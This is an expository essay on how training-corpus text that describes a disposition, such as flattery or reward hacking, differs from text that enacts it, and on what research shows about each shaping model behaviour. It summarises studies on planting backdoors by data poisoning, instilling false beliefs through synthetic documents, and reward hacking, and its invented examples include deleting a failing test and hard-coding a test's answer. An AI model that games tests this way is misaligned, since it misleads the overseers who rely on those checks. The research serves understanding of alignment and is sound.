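# Text that describes a disposition and text that enacts it in pretraining data

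## How text in a training corpus can shape what a model does

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, over and over, what comes next. Its developers fit it to an enormous collection of existing text, the training corpus, and much of the finished model's behaviour goes back to what that collection contains. Human habits enter a corpus in two ways: people write about a habit, and people write out of the habit. Two invented texts show the difference. The first comes from a popular history article:

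> Courtiers flattered the king because their income depended on his favour. A man who told him his verses were clumsy could lose his pension that same day, and every rival in the room knew it.

The second is a letter from one such courtier:

> Sire, I read your verses until the candle failed, and then found I had them by heart. Had Homer lived to hear them, he would have burned his own.

Suppose one model trains on many articles like the first text, and another on many letters like the second. The first model should be able to finish a sentence about why courtiers flatter, and the second should be able to continue a letter that opens with "Sire". It is much harder to predict what either model will do when a user shows it a mediocre poem and asks for an opinion. The second model might have learned to flatter, or only the conventions of writing to kings. The first might flatter too, even though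 the articles contain no flattering sentences, because it learned from them that people in a weak position do.

### Next-token prediction

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model takes in a stretch of real text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that the token that really came next would have received a higher probability. The quantity that this procedure lowers is the cross-entropy loss, which Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, sets out in a form that comes to this:

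loss = average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens)

The average runs over positions in the corpus. Say that the words "Your verses are" occur 100 times, and that "sublime" follows 80 times and "weak" 20 times. A model that gives "sublime" 0.8 and "weak" 0.2 has an average loss of 0.50 at that point (with natural logarithms). A model that splits its prediction evenly has a loss of 0.69. One that puts 0.99 on "sublime" and 0.01 on "weak" does worse still, at 0.93. If a model could represent any function whatever, its loss would be lowest when its predictions matched the frequencies in the corpus exactly:

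p(next token | context) = count(context followed by that token) / count(context)

These formulas have no term for truth, approval or who is speaking. The loss is computed token by token in the same way for the article and the letter. Training on the article raises the probability of explanatory words in an explanatory setting, and training on the letter raises the probability of compliments in a letter to a king.

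Real models match the corpus frequencies only partly. Izzo tested this on Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and a public training corpus. The sample was balanced between rare and common strings and between short and long ones. The match was almost perfect for about 20% of the sample. Agreement generally improved with model size and further training, but a long tail of strings still matched poorly.

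Most strings of even twenty tokens occur only once in a pretraining corpus, and a user's request will usually not occur in it at all. The model then has no frequency of continuations to match, so its output depends on how it generalises from texts that resemble the request in some respect. An article about flattery and a flattering letter both resemble a request to judge a poem, but in different respects, and the training loss alone does not determine which resemblance shapes the response.

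### The stages of training

The models documented in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) are a convenient example because all of their training data is public. They were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly text from the web and other crawled sources. Other developers use more data, and the corpus for *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has over 32 trillion tokens. A corpus that large can contain a lot of even a rare kind of text. If flattering letters made up one token in a million, they would come to more than 32 million tokens.

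Midtraining comes next and uses a different mix of data. The term has no standard definition, but *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically with less data than pretraining and more than post-training. For Olmo 3, the developers used 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering, and deliberately included some examples of instructions and step-by-step reasoning. They then completed the Olmo 3 base model by training it further on long documents. A base model continues text and has not yet been trained to answer as an assistant would. Given the first line of the courtier's letter, it will probably write more of the letter.

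Post-training uses example conversations, pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model took 56 days, about 47 for the base model and about nine for post-training.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. The courtier would then be one character among very many, and how much of him ends up in the Assistant is an open question. The account organises a range of evidence, but it does not by itself predict how many such letters it would take to influence the Assistant.

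### Finetuning as a substitute for pretraining

The cleanest experiment would pretrain two models from scratch on corpora that differ only in the text of interest. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran experiments of this kind on the effects of text about AI systems. Each run of a 6.9-billion-parameter model took about 20,000 hours of computing on an H100, a high-end AI chip. At two dollars an hour, the rate the Olmo 3 team uses for its own estimate, each run would cost about $40,000, even though these models are well behind the frontier. Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat their runs with different random seeds.

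Most researchers therefore finetune a model that someone else has trained, which means continuing its training on a much smaller set of texts. When those texts are ordinary documents and the loss is still next-token prediction, finetuning approximates pretraining with much less compute.

Finetuning is only an approximate stand-in for pretraining on the same documents, because the new text comes last and is concentrated. Tice and colleagues inserted synthetic documents at different points in training and found that, for base models, the latest insertion had the largest effect. About half a billion tokens in the final 1% of training shifted behaviour more than did roughly ten times as much text spread over the whole run. After post-training, the ranking of insertion points was less clear. A finetuning result may therefore overstate what the same documents would do if they were scattered through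 a pretraining corpus, at least when researchers measure the effect straight away.

The form of finetuning most relevant here is synthetic document finetuning. Researchers use one language model to write many documents that take a chosen claim for granted, then train another model on them as if they were more pretraining text. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes a full version of the procedure. One false claim used in the training documents is that cakes normally bake at 450°F (the true figure is 350°F).

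1. They write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, with background and consequences.
2. A language model proposes types of document (news articles, textbooks, academic papers), then ideas for documents of each type, then writes the documents, and finally criticises and revises them.
3. The researchers put a fixed tag in front of every document, leave the tag out of the loss, and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these precautions the model brings up the claim in answer to unrelated questions.
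4. They finetune a model on the result, 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages, with a pretraining-style loss.

The model then tended to use the false temperature in tasks that do not ask about it, such as writing code for a smart oven, and it usually kept to the false claim when a second model argued against it. Training was much less effective at instilling claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Variety among the documents mattered a good deal, as training only on paraphrases of the world description generalised less well. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used smaller sets, training models on 10,000 documents per fact in a single pass.

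Other groups have applied the method to facts about how a model behaves rather than facts about the world. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, wrote documents that discussed a model's supposed tendency to game its tests but were designed not to demonstrate it. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained on documents about a model's intended values between pretraining and the finetuning meant to instil those values. Both sets of documents are like the articles about courtiers in the opening example, and neither is meant to work as the letter does, so experiments of this type measure only the effect of text that describes a disposition.

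Hu and colleagues name the volume of text as a key limitation of their work. Their two sets contained 92 million and 150 million tokens, though most of the change in behaviour came within about the first 59 million.

### How a disposition differs from a fact

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations, such as flattering, deferring, or cheating on tests. A fact, by contrast, can be stated in one sentence, such as "Cakes bake at 350°F." This is true or false, a document either states or implies it or does neither, and a researcher can check whether a model has learned it by asking the model.

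One sentence, such as "Courtiers flatter", can describe a disposition. A courtier's letter can show the same disposition without mentioning flattery or making any claim about how courtiers behave. The signs are his choice to compare the king to Homer, the lack of criticism and, above all, what he writes on other occasions. One letter cannot establish the disposition, since a sincere admirer with poor judgement might have written the same words. The case becomes strong if the courtier praises the king's good and bad poems alike, and changes his opinion when the king does. Such evidence comes from the way many texts are written, and most of them never name the disposition.

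Testing a model for a disposition also takes more than one prompt. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, show how misleading a single prompt can be, using a much simpler trait than flattery: a model's habit of giving the same answer where many would do. They asked each question 30 times directly and then in 30 everyday scenarios, and multiplied the share of direct answers that gave the favourite by the share of scenarios in which it came back. Asked for a random popular butterfly, one Olmo 3 model named the monarch in 100% of direct trials and 93% of scenarios, a score of 0.93. Asked for a random number, it said 42 in 73% of direct trials but only 13% of scenarios, a score of about 0.09. Across four models, only about a quarter of the strong preferences found under direct questioning persisted in the scenarios.

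### Why researchers count

If a model flatters its users, its developers will want to know which training documents the habit came from. The number of documents affects the remedy. They can find and delete a few documents, but they cannot filter out millions of letters, reviews and acknowledgements without losing much of the corpus. If the habit came from that many documents, they would have to add text that counteracts it or rely on post-training.

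Vo and colleagues tested the Olmo 3 models at successive stages of training. The base model had preferences that stayed the same across scenarios for 9.8% of questions, and this rose to 12.6% by the end of post-training. Over the same stages, preferences that depended on wording rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. This suggests that most of the stable preferences were present before the model was trained as an assistant, though a preference for a particular butterfly is very different from a way of treating people.

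There is evidence both that a few documents can be enough to shape what a model does and that it can take very many. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a chosen trigger, in models that they pretrained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The number of planted documents needed stayed nearly the same however large the corpus was, so text that makes up a small share of a corpus doesn't necessarily have a small effect. But backdoors are a special case, because hardly any other text in the corpus bears on what should follow an unusual trigger, whereas a lot of it bears on how to respond to somebody's poem, and much of that text is blunt.

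Vo and colleagues provide evidence for the opposite answer. They searched the Olmo 3 finetuning data for examples that could explain each of 1,590 biased answers, and traced only a small fraction to a particular example. They searched by keyword and did not search the pretraining corpus, so they may have missed a compact source for some of the untraced answers.

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) estimated how much individual pretraining documents influenced a model's answers. In the larger model, with 35 billion parameters, the size of that influence varied less for reasoning questions than for factual ones. A disposition seems closer to a way of reasoning than to a fact, and if so, its sources are probably diffuse too. This is an argument from analogy, so it is only weak evidence.

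The amount of training text can also change what a model learns, not just how strongly it learns it. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* describes experiments in which small models were trained to identify the larger of two countries. Models with little training data for the task learned only shortcuts, such as picking the name that is more common in text, while models with a lot of data started with that shortcut and then moved directly to correct answers.

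A count still does not establish a cause. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, started from patterns of internal activity that make models behave harmfully when researchers amplify them, and ranked a million web documents by how strongly they set off the same patterns. The top of the ranking was full of villains and domination. Yet finetuning on those documents did not reliably make models behave harmfully, while finetuning on machine-written questions and answers derived from the same content did. Anyone who had counted the villain stories and stopped there would have had a plausible culprit and no conviction. (The web documents also came from a stand-in corpus, since the models' real pretraining data is secret.)

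To apply any of this to flattery, a researcher must first decide what to count. In an invented corpus of 1,000 documents, 30 are articles about flattery, and 5 of those quote a flatterer at length. Another 200 are letters and reviews that flatter without using the word. A search for "flattery" finds 30 documents, or 3%. A reader who marks every document containing flattering words finds 205, and one who also includes the other articles about flattery finds 230. All three figures correctly answer "how often does flattery occur?", so researchers need rules for choosing among them. Counting tokens instead of documents would change the shares again, since articles tend to be long and letters short.

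## What it is for a text to describe a disposition or to enact it

The invented corpus gave three different counts because a document can involve flattery either by making a claim about it or by containing words that flatter. Each has its own test, and a text can pass one, both or neither.

### The two tests

A passage describes a disposition if it makes a claim about it, whether true or false. The claim might be that somebody has the disposition ("The duke flatters everyone above him") or lacks it ("The chancellor never flattered a soul"). It might also be about how common the disposition is, what causes it or what it consists of. A libel that falsely calls the duke a flatterer still describes flattery. A passage can also describe a disposition without naming it, as "He has never heard a royal poem he didn't admire" does with flattery.

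A passage enacts a disposition if its words, said in earnest by their speaker, would be an instance of it. Speakers are in earnest if they are really addressing someone and are not joking, reciting or quoting. They don't have to believe what they say. A courtier who thinks the king's odes are dreadful but praises them to keep his pension is in earnest in this sense. The speaker is whoever the text gives the words to, which in a novel's dialogue is the character and not the novelist. The words don't have to have been said aloud, because the test is what they would be if somebody said them.

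Whether a text passes the enactment test depends on the situation. A man who tells a poet "This is the best thing you have written" is flattering her if he has not read the poem, but he may be telling the truth if he has. The text often gives enough context to decide. When it doesn't, the reader has to judge what people usually mean by such words, so readers will probably disagree more often about enactment than about description.

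Both tests also have to be applied to a named disposition, because a text can describe one disposition and enact another. "Your Majesty has never once been vain" describes vanity, by denying it, and enacts flattery. If the named disposition is flattery, the history article about courtiers only describes it and the courtier's letter only enacts it. A courtier could do both by writing, "Sire, I flatter the others because they need it. With you I have only to tell the truth." The first sentence describes his own flattery, and the two together flatter the king. Most text in any corpus neither describes nor enacts flattery, including some that contains the word, such as the sentence "'Flatter' has seven letters."

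### Use and mention

Philosophers' standard terms for what is odd about that last sentence are "use" and "mention". In "Jim went to Paris", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005), the speaker uses the word "Jim" to talk about a man. In "'Jim' has three letters", the speaker mentions the word, meaning that he talks about the word itself. One might apply this distinction to texts about dispositions and say that the letter uses flattering words and the article mentions them.

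On one strict view of mention, the contents of a quotation are irrelevant to the sentence around it. The logicians Alfred Tarski, in 1933, and W. V. Quine, in 1940, both described the view that a word together with its quotation marks is a single name without meaningful parts. Quine wrote that in "'Cicero' has six letters", the personal name matters no more to the statement than the verb "let" does inside "letters". (Scholars dispute whether either man held the view.) If a historian quoted the courtier's whole letter, the quotation would be one very long name on this view. That might be acceptable as a theory of what the historian's sentence means, but it is a poor guide to training text, because a model still trains on the compliments inside the quotation marks.

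Ordinary reporting is also a problem for the strict view. Donald Davidson pointed out in 1979 that a writer can use and mention the same words at once, as in 'The duke said that the ode "left Homer nothing to do".' The quoted words complete the writer's own sentence and also record how the duke put it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this mixed quotation as one of the most common forms of quotation, and it appears throughout newspapers. Paul Saka's account allows for such cases because it starts from the speaker's intention. On his account, any utterance brings to mind both a word's usual referent and the word itself, and quotation marks signal that the speaker means to pick out something in addition to the usual referent or instead of it.

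People don't always mark a mention. A man who says "My name is Donald" is talking about a name, without quotation marks or any change of voice. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson extended the idea to irony in 1981. On their account, an ironist echoes a thought to show an attitude towards it, usually scorn. A courtier who mutters "Another masterpiece" to mock the king's poem is echoing praise, but in writing his words look the same as sincere praise.

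Unmarked mention is common online too. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, studied replies that challenge hateful or false posts. Such a reply has to repeat some of what it rejects, as when somebody writes that it is inaccurate to call a vaccine "an experimental gene therapy". Across 1,826 pairs of post and reply, the longest shared run of text averaged 3.44 words. The paper also separates mention from the question of what a speaker believes, because people can use words without asserting anything, for instance by asking a question. Text can likewise enact a disposition without asserting anything, as when someone flatters a person by asking, "Is there anything you cannot do?"

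Mention concerns words and description concerns conduct, so the distinction between use and mention doesn't map onto the distinction between enacting and describing. A writer who states that courtiers flatter describes a disposition, though he uses all of his words and mentions none. Someone who counts the letters in "flatter" mentions a word but describes nobody. A courtier uses the words of his letter to flatter, while a historian who prints the letter mentions words that would flatter if someone said them in earnest. Knowing that a writer is mentioning some words is therefore not enough to settle either test, but it helps to show whether enacting words stand on their own or inside another text. Enacting words framed by another text, like the letter in the historian's book, are an embedded enactment.

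### Quotation as demonstration

In 1990, the psychologists Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig gave a better explanation of why quoted speech can still sound servile. They argued that quoting someone means demonstrating what he did, much as one might imitate his walk. Shan (2012), in *Metadiscourse as Unquotation*, reproduces the central passage of their proposal that quotations "depict rather than describe".

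In their example, Alice tells Ben what George said. She wants to convey George's question and how timidly he asked it. George spoke French, but Alice speaks English, at her own pitch. Her English and her pitch support the demonstration but aren't part of what she is showing about George. If she smirks while she speaks, the smirk is her comment on him. Only the question and the timid manner depict George, and Alice relies on Ben to tell these features apart.

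Quotation is therefore selective. A reporter who passes on the substance of a compliment without its gushing tone may produce a quotation that is no longer flattering. A reporter can also express her own attitude through the way she performs the words, as in parody.

Clark and Gerrig class quotations as nonserious actions, so when Alice quotes George's question, she is not asking it herself. The courtier who writes to the king is performing a serious action and is not demonstrating anyone's behaviour. Enactment includes both his letter and a quotation from it, so it is broader than demonstration. Their verb "depict" can also be misleading, because in everyday English an article can "depict" courtiers as flatterers just by claiming that they flatter, which is description.

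### Telling and showing

Literary theory has the oldest version of the contrast. In the third book of the *Republic*, Plato separated plain narration, in which the poet speaks in his own voice, from mimesis (which can be translated as "enactment"), in which he speaks as one of his characters, according to the *Diegesis* entry in the Living Handbook of Narratology.

Modern critics talk of telling and showing instead. A textbook example of telling is "John was angry with his wife." In the showing version, John looks at her with clenched fists, gets up, bangs the door and leaves the house. Critics agree little about what the difference is. The Living Handbook of Narratology's *Telling vs. Showing* entry lists seven meanings in current use. Some concern whether there is a narrator, whether there is dialogue, or how fast the story moves. Another concerns whether the text states a character's traits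 and dispositions or leaves readers to infer them. Köppe (2014), in *On the very idea of the telling vs. showing distinction*, argues that the competing accounts rest on incompatible intuitions and hardly seem to be about the same thing. He proposes that the distinction depends on a particular kind of imagining by the reader. That may well be the right way to unify the literary accounts, but it would be an awkward basis for counting texts, since two readers can imagine the same paragraph differently.

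The meaning that concerns stated and unstated dispositions looks closest to the distinction between describing and enacting, but the two differ because a passage can show anger without enacting it. The sentences about the fists and the door contain no angry words, and their narrator is quite calm. If John had said, "You have made a fool of me in front of my own mother", his words would enact anger. Text can reproduce what John said but can only report what he did with the door, which is an example of Gérard Genette's general point in 1972 that "mimesis in words can only be mimesis of words".

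### Dispositions that lie in words and dispositions that lie in acts

Genette's point matters much more for some dispositions than for others. People flatter mostly by talking or writing, so a corpus can contain flattery itself. They defer to a superior partly through words and partly through actions. Reward hacking, which means gaming a measure of success without doing the work it is meant to measure, consists mainly of acts. Invented examples show what each looks like in text.

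| Disposition | Description | Report of one act | Enactment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | "He praises whatever the king writes." | "On Monday he praised the new ode." | "Sire, this ode leaves Homer nothing to do." |
| Deference | "She gives way to her manager on everything." | "He frowned, and she withdrew the plan." | "You know best. I'll withdraw the plan." |
| Reward hacking | "The program looks for ways to pass tests without doing the task." | "It deleted the test that it was failing." | The command that deletes the test |

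A report of a single act meets neither test. "He frowned, and she withdrew the plan" is not a deferential remark. It makes a claim that could be true or false, but the claim is about one occasion, and she may have withdrawn the plan because she saw that it was bad. Adding "as usual" can turn the report into a description, since "He frowned and, as usual, she withdrew the plan" ascribes a habit to her. A story can also describe the habit by reporting enough similar acts that no other reading is reasonable. Otherwise, it is best to give reports of acts their own label. The extra label will not matter much for flattery, because flattering words are so common, but it may cover much of what ordinary prose contains about reward hacking.

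Text can still enact reward hacking if the act consists of writing. Suppose a programming task calls for a function that squares any number, but the test uses only 7. A function that returns 49 for 7 and nothing sensible for any other input passes the test without doing the task, so the code is an instance of reward hacking, just as the letter is an instance of flattery. Hu and colleagues had to leave such code out of the documents they wrote to discuss reward hacking without demonstrating it. Deference can consist of saying nothing, which leaves no text to collect. For example, an employee who sees a mistake in a meeting and keeps quiet because her manager made it has deferred to him.

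### Hard cases

Dialogue in a novel is the most familiar kind of embedded enactment. A duke might say, "Sire, no living poet could touch this," which would be flattery from a duke who said it in earnest. According to Lancaster University's account of how fiction presents speech, direct speech like this contains the speech act, the proposition, and the words and structures the character used. The enactment fades as the text keeps less of his wording. "The duke said that no living poet could touch it" keeps the proposition and some of the wording, while "The duke praised the poem" keeps only the speech act and reports what he did.

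Grammatical form is only a rough guide to how much of a speaker's wording a text preserves. According to the Living Handbook of Narratology's *Speech Representation* entry, some indirect speech keeps a speaker's turns of phrase, while some direct speech is highly stylised. The most difficult form is free indirect speech, in which a narrator takes over a character's manner without quotation marks: "The duke leaned towards the throne. Oh, it was sublime, simply sublime, and no living poet could touch it now!" The second sentence alone doesn't show whether the duke or the narrator is gushing. This sort of ambiguity was central to the 1857 trial over *Madame Bovary*, in which the court had to consider whether indecent sentiments in free indirect form belonged to the author. The surrounding text usually makes clear whose voice it is. If the sentence gives the duke's speech, it is an embedded enactment.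 If the narrator is courting the king's favour in his own voice, it is an enactment without a frame.

A chat transcript in a news story is classified much like the dialogue in the novel, although here a real system produced the words. Suppose an article about a chatbot that flatters its users includes part of a conversation in which the chatbot calls a man's plan to sell ice by post "visionary". The reporter's paragraphs describe the chatbot's disposition. The chatbot's own lines pass the enactment test, and they are embedded because the article frames them. The man's questions pass neither test. Whether an enactment is embedded depends on the document around it, so if a reader copied the conversation to a forum without the article, the chatbot's lines would be unchanged but no longer embedded.

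A manual on how to flatter is harder to classify because much of it consists of instructions. "Ask him how he does it, then shake your head in wonder" is neither true nor false, and strictly it fails the description test. But in a manual on flattery, the instruction implies that this is a way to flatter people, and most manuals also contain explicit claims (for example, that vain men prefer praise of their taste to praise of their looks), so it is reasonable to count the instructions as description. Sample lines such as "I would never have dared to put it so simply" have no speaker yet, because they are written for any reader to use. They would be flattery if a reader said them to someone, so they are embedded enactments, with the instructions as their frame.

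The frame of a parody is often not stated in the text. A magazine prints a mock letter from a courtier: "Sire, I have had the ode tattooed on both my children." The author is making fun of courtiers, but the letter's speaker is an imaginary courtier who means every word, and from him it would be flattery, so the letter is another embedded enactment. Readers may recognize the parody only from the name of the magazine or the absurdity of the tattoos. The Living Handbook of Narratology connects parody with Mikhail Bakhtin's view of the novel as a dialogue between voices, and a parody has two voices in the same words, here the courtier's and the satirist's. It is better to say that a passage describes a disposition only if it states a claim about that disposition or leaves no other reasonable reading. One could argue that the letter also describes courtiers, since it suggests that they flatter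 to excess, but if such a loose suggestion counted as a claim, almost any flattering letter would count as a description of flatterers.

"I always agree with my boss" is a description, although the first person makes it look like an enactment. The speaker makes a claim about his own conduct, and his colleagues could tell us whether it is true. Whether a text describes or enacts a disposition is a separate question from who speaks and whom the text describes. The speaker isn't agreeing with his boss by saying the sentence, at least if he says it to a friend in a bar, where it is rather candid. If he says it to the boss, who has just asked him for a second opinion, the same words are deferential as well as being about deference, and they pass both tests. A document that records only the sentence, and not whom it was meant for, can't support reading it as deferential.

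A sentence in a review of a book on flattery can pass both tests: "This magnificent study, surely the finest of our age, proves that courtiers flattered because they were afraid." The sentence ascribes flattery to courtiers. It also flatters the book's author, assuming that the reviewer wants her favour and the study is nothing special. The courtiers are the bearers for the first test and the reviewer is the bearer for the second, so anyone who labels such text has to record the bearer for each test separately. If the reviewer had given the same praise to a book on another subject, he would still have enacted flattery without describing it.

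The last case is a condemnation that quotes at length. A preacher gives a sermon against flattery, and three quarters of it is a speech by a notorious flatterer, which he reads out to disgust the congregation. The preacher's own sentences describe flattery. His disgust doesn't give the description a negative polarity, because he insists that flatterers do flatter. The speech is an embedded enactment whatever the preacher thinks of it, because the test concerns the man who first gave it. This may seem to conflict with Gligorić and colleagues, who object to treating a reply as hateful because it repeats hateful words. They are right about content moderation, where the issue is what the person who posted the reply was doing. A researcher who studies training data also needs to know which words are there for a model to predict, and those include the flatterer's.

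### The passage as the unit

The sermon shows how much information a single label for a whole document can leave out. Suppose the sermon has 2,000 words, and 1,500 of them are the flatterer's. Labelling it as describing flattery leaves out three quarters of the text, while labelling it as enacting flattery leaves out the preacher's argument. Labelling it as both gives it the same label as a 300-page novel in which a character makes a single fawning remark.

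It usually works better to cut a document wherever the speaker or the frame changes and apply the tests to each piece. In most prose, a piece will be a paragraph, a speech or a block quotation. The labeller records whether each piece describes the disposition, whether it enacts it, and whether an enactment is embedded. The sermon then contributes 500 words of description and 1,500 words of embedded enactment, and the novel contributes a single line. Cutting more finely has little benefit, so a sentence of mixed quotation, such as the reporter's sentence completed by five of the duke's words, can stay whole and carry more than one label.

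Labellers still have to read each passage in context. They cannot classify free indirect speech without the surrounding sentences, and a sample line from a manual is just a compliment when read on its own. A passage can also be too short to contain the disposition. If a courtier flatters the king by changing his opinion whenever the king does, the flattery would show only in something longer than a single letter, such as a volume of his collected letters. The function that returns 49 raises the same problem, because it looks like cheating only when read alongside the task and the test.

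## How a description can change behaviour

The sentence "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" describes a disposition but contains no German. Training on it makes a model more likely to write "German" after "The Pangolin chatbot answers in". If someone then asks the model how Pangolin would reply to "What's the weather like today?", the training has done nothing directly to make "Es ist sonnig" more likely than "It's sunny", because neither reply was in the text that the model had to predict.

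Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, write this gap as two separate losses, which come to:

description loss = −log p(description | name)

behaviour loss = −log p(reply | name, question)

Here, "name" means whatever points to the description, such as "Pangolin" or the title of a programming task. Training on descriptions lowers the description loss. It can also lower the behaviour loss as a side effect, because both predictions depend on the same parameters.

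Researchers call the side effect out-of-context reasoning, because the model's behaviour draws on information that was in its training data but is not in the prompt. For example, if a model answers in German because the prompt mentions Pangolin, it must have learned the link between Pangolin and German in training, since the prompt didn't tell it to use German.

### Seven fictitious chatbots

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, tested whether a model can act on a description without having seen an example. They invented seven chatbots, including Pangolin, finetuned base models on the descriptions, and asked each model 100 questions per chatbot. The test prompt included the chatbot's name and a question, but no description of how the chatbot behaves.

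Berglund and colleagues first finetuned GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, on 300 identical copies of each description. This failed, as the model produced the right behaviour at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before finetuning. They attributed the difference to noise in the automatic grading of one task.

Next they had ChatGPT rewrite each description in 300 ways ("Want German? Talk to Pangolin") and checked by hand that no version performed the task. Accuracy rose to 17%, and to 37% when they also added descriptions of three more chatbots with 50 sample exchanges for each. This enacting text shows only the behaviour of other chatbots, so it could only help by showing the model that a chatbot's description predicts its replies. The exchanges had no effect without the paraphrases.

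The average of 37% hides very large differences between the chatbots:

| Chatbot | Described behaviour | Share correct, largest GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Quokka | Always says "I am helpful, harmless, and honest" | 1.0 |
| Raccoon | Gives the antonym of an adjective | 0.7 |
| Aardvark | Gives a country's calling code | 0.6 |
| Kakapo | Picks out the name in a text | 0.1 |
| Narwhal | Says whether a text is positive or negative | 0.1 |
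| Pangolin | Answers in German | 0.0 |
| Albatross | Answers incorrectly | 0.0 |

Quokka is a doubtful case, because nobody can describe its behaviour without quoting the phrase. Its descriptions therefore include an enactment, and the model could succeed by repeating words it had trained on. Without Quokka, the average falls to about 25% for the largest model and to almost zero for the smallest GPT-3 model, which scored 10% overall.

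Pangolin, an often-cited example, scored zero under this prompt. It did much better in a harder test, where the prompt did not name the chatbot but referred to it by a phrase such as "Latent's AI assistant". Some training documents stated that the company Latent had released Pangolin and others that Pangolin speaks German, but none linked Latent to German. With one wording of the prompt, GPT-3 models replied in German to most questions, which is hard to explain unless they combined the two facts. The other chatbots mostly scored close to zero in this test, and no model averaged more than 9%. The wording of the prompt can evidently have a large effect on whether a description changes a model's behaviour.

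Accuracy in the one-step test rose with model size, from 10% to 14%, 29% and 37% across four sizes of GPT-3. Part of this rise comes from greater skill at the tasks themselves, since a model that doesn't know the calling code for Zimbabwe can't act as Aardvark however well it has absorbed the description. Larger models also did better when Berglund and colleagues put the description in the prompt, which always worked better than leaving it in the training data. Even the smallest models could learn to state what each chatbot does but did poorly when they had to do it themselves, so their memory of the descriptions didn't limit their accuracy.

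These experiments used small finetuning sets that consisted almost entirely of relevant documents. Mixing in ordinary web text until it made up 80% of the data lowered accuracy only modestly. This is somewhat reassuring, but the remaining 20% is still a very large share for a pretraining corpus.

A description can also have a delayed effect. In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues finetuned two copies of LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, on the chatbot documents, but left the descriptions of Pangolin out of one set. They then trained both copies by reinforcement learning to write film reviews as Pangolin, with this score:

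reward = positivity of the review (0 to 1) + 10 if the review is in German

The prompts were in English and did not mention German. The copy without the descriptions learned to write glowing reviews but never received the bonus, so its reward levelled off at about 0.94. After 500 training steps, the copy with the descriptions was writing in German 88% of the time, for a reward of about 9.2. Presumably the descriptions made German just likely enough for the model to produce it occasionally, and reinforcement learning then made it more frequent. If so, testing a base model may understate a description's effect after post-training, at least when post-training rewards the described behaviour.

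### When descriptions and demonstrations disagree

The chatbot experiments gave the model no examples that contradicted a description. A real corpus will contain many. For example, a courtier might call himself blunt in his memoir but not be blunt in his letters. Meinke and Evans (2023), in *Tell, Don't Show*, built training sets with this kind of conflict.

They finetuned Llama-2 7B Chat, a later Meta model that had already been post-trained, on exchanges in which an assistant helps with broken objects but refuses to help with ailing body parts. For example, it starts its reply with "Sure" when asked about a chair and "Sorry" when asked about an ear. They also added statements, each in 200 phrasings, about body parts and objects that never came up in the exchanges. Some stated that chatbots should answer questions about a particular body part, and others that chatbots should refuse questions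 about a particular object, both contrary to the pattern in the exchanges.

To isolate the effect of the statements, they compared this model with one trained on the exchanges alone:

shift = log[p(Sure) / p(Sorry)] with the statements − log[p(Sure) / p(Sorry)] without them

Meinke and Evans reversed the sign for statements that called for refusal, so a positive shift always means the model moved in the direction the statement implied. Shifts are measured in nats, and a shift of 0.69 nats doubles the odds. The average over 20 training runs was 0.58 nats, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.94. That multiplies the odds by about 1.8, which would raise a 1% chance of "Sure" to 1.8%. Meinke and Evans give 3%, which is more than this average implies. The effect seems real, but hardly any users would notice it.

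A second task let them compare models of different sizes. The training examples were short profiles of teachers, in which 80% of those from European countries were men and 80% of those from African countries were women, or the reverse. Statements about countries without profiles then contradicted the pattern, for example that nearly all teachers in Italy are women. The last column below shows how each shift would change a 20% chance.

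| Model | Parameters | Shift in nats | A 20% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.4 billion | 0.31 | 25% |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 0.18 | 23% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 0.36 | 26% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.52 | 30% |
| Llama-2 | 7 billion | 1.46 | 52% |
| Llama-2 | 13 billion | 0.99 | 40% |

A model whose predictions matched the statements would be at roughly 90%. The GPT-3 models stayed much closer to the pattern in the profiles, and a model more than 400 times as large as the smallest moved only slightly further from it. The effects in the Llama-2 models were larger but didn't increase with model size. Model family seems to matter more here than the number of parameters.

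Differences in the skill each task requires could explain much of the apparent conflict between this result and the chatbot experiments, where scale clearly helped. A model needs only one word to make a teacher female, while acting as Aardvark or Raccoon takes knowledge that small models may lack. Neither group tested this explanation.

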